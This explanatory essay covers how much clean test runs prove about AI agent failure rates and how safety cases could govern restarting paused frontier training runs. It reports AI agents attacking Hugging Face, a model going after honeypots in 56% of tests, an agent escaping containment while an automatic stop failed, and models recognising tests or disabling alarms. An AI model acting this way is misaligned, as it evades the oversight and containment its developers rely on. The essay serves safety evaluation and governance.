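Before each stage of a restart, the developer will usually point to a series of tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the true chance of a failure in one run is *p*, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that such a result leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

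The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were above 3/*n*, there would have been a more than 95% chance of at least one failure. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows at 100,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
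| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero. But a developer can't use 3,000 clean runs to rule out 100 failures a day. If one of those runs had failed, the limit would rise to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 160 failures a day.

Staff have to choose the number of runs in advance and report every series. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and a team repeats its series of 3,000 runs until one series has no failures, making small repairs that don't help in between. Each series has about a 5% chance of being clean, so after 14 attempts the team is slightly more likely than not to have a clean series to show the person who approves the restart.

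The runs also have to be independent. A team that repeats 30 tasks 100 times each has 3,000 runs but has sampled only 30 tasks. If some kinds of task trigger the failure every time and others never do, the upper limit for new tasks is closer to 3/30, or 10%. The upper limit also doubles if the grader detects only half of the failures.

The limit does not apply where real conditions differ from those in the tests. Suppose 1% of the real work is of a kind the tests did not include, such as tasks with broken tools. The 3,000 clean runs set no limit on how often the agent fails at that work. If it failed every time, there would be 1,000 failures a day, on top of up to 99 from the rest of the work. A model that recognises tests makes this worse because every test run then differs from real work in the same way, so 300,000 clean runs could be as uninformative as 3,000.

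OpenAI's tests of Astra show how much can be learned despite these limits. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face, and added honeypots, tempting targets that the agent has no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI does not say how many tests it ran, but even ten would make the contrast convincing, because a model with Sol's failure rate would have about a 0.03% chance of passing ten tests in a row (0.44¹⁰).

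Astra therefore clearly behaved better than Sol in this setting, but how rarely it fails is much less certain. With 100 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be 3%. OpenAI cautions that the figures describe the test conditions, with cyber safeguards switched off, not normal use. It built the honeypots to resemble an attack that had already happened, and presumably paid close attention to such behaviour while training Astra. The test is therefore good evidence about the known fault but weaker evidence about the wider class of faults.

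Restarting in stages limits the damage from the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a developer has 3,000 clean runs, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. If it allows another 3,000 runs in the next stage, it should expect about three failures at most. If that stage is clean, the developer has 6,000 clean runs and a limit of about 1 in 2,000, so it can allow 6,000 more, again expecting about three failures at most. If every stage is clean, five doublings bring the total to 96,000 runs, nearly a full day's use at 100,000 runs a day. If the developer had gone to full scale after the first 3,000 runs, it might have had 100 failures on the first day.

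This works only while each stage resembles the ones before it. When the developer gives the agent a new tool or access to a wider network, the developer should restart the count for work that uses it. Three failures must also be tolerable. If a single failure could kill people, the developer needs another kind of evidence before the work starts.

### Safety cases as the standard for a restart

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence into an argument for a claim about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that it must state its scope, meaning the conditions in which it holds. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator uses it to decide. The reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

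A simple case for restarting one training run might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | One model, training offline for 30 days, with no change to its tools |
| Claim | The chance that an agent contacts an outside system for more than two minutes is below 1% |
| Argument | This can happen only if the containment fails and the alarm or automatic stop fails too. The first has at most a 5% chance and the second at most 10%, so both together have at most 0.5% |
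| Evidence | 60 month-long attack exercises in which nothing got out, and 30 shutdown drills that all worked |

The evidence supports each of the two figures, by the 3/*n* rule. But the argument multiplies them, which is correct only if the two failures are independent. An agent skilled enough to escape may also be able to disable the alarm. The written argument exposes this assumption, which a reviewer might miss in a list of successful tests. The developer could then test the alarm against an agent that has already escaped from a practice sandbox.

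Buhl and colleagues stress that in a safety case, the developer has to argue for an outcome, not just list the good practices it followed, because it could follow them all and still have an unsafe system. In their sketch of a safety case for a released model, risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million per year or higher. An operating record without such an event would be enough to show that the risk is below this threshold only if it covered about 30 million system-years, so nearly all the support would have to come from other sources.

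Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries adopted them after accidents showed that a company could obey every design rule without examining whether its system was safe. There is little experimental evidence that safety cases work, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, though most practitioners think they do. Critics say they create false confidence, because a good case is very hard to write and just as hard to review.

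OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 during the second pause, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run may continue. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operation and incident investigation.

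The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the precautions. Developers would check training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the testing environment. They would attack their sandboxes using checkpoints from the runs those sandboxes must contain, keep transcripts where nobody can alter them, and pause dangerous runs automatically. They would also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. Measuring this recognition addresses the main weakness of clean test results, provided that a model can't hide it.

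Most of these items are good practices, but a developer would still have to argue that together they make a particular run safe enough. The escape of 20 September shows why, because OpenAI had both a monitor and an automatic stop in place and only the monitor worked. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz is unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of present practice.

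Safety engineers have a more basic complaint about how AI developers and researchers use the term. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reviewed the earlier literature on AI safety cases, including the paper by Buhl and colleagues. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries.
2. In those industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design, let it influence their decisions, and keep revising it until they retire the system.
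3. Most of the AI literature proposes to write the case after development, to justify a release.
4. The success of the original method is therefore a poor reason to trust the AI version.

Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft engines. An airline can trust an engine because its designers reduced the danger at every stage, and the final tests are only one part of the evidence. An AI developer that trains a model, tests it and finds nothing wrong has only the test results. They warn that the result can be "paper safety", in which the document is used only to approve a decision the company has already made. They also criticise a published example that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two.

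The criticism is partly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who mention that some industries update their safety cases throughout a system's life and say that they use release only as their main example. But the danger it identifies is real for a restart, because a company that has paused for two weeks and wants to resume on a fixed date will be tempted to assume that resuming then will be safe and write the case to support that conclusion.

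OpenAI's proposal partly answers the criticism. It applies during training, when the results can still change how the company builds the model, but it covers only reinforcement learning and excludes internal use and release. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a case by stage in this way because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, a model that learns in training to get round restrictions may do so later in a customer's system. Feakins and colleagues also want the case to cover the organisation, and argue that a safe organisation matters more as systems become more capable. OpenAI would therefore need to show that staff will pass on a warning and stop a run at a weekend, since failures of that kind contributed to the events of June and July.

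A safety case also needs an expiry rule to be useful for restarts. If an incident disproves one of its assumptions, approval lapses at once and the run stops until somebody has revised the case. The developer should write this rule along with the case, because the run's owners will otherwise argue that the broken assumption was minor.

Review is the least developed part of the system. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body for early 2027, which could set requirements for such cases. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every company prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass agreed levels of capability. They suggest measuring capability mainly by how well a model predicts text, and basing the first requirement on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that text-prediction scores are hard to compare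 between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the levels. Until someone else has that power, a company that wants to resume work will judge its own case for doing so.
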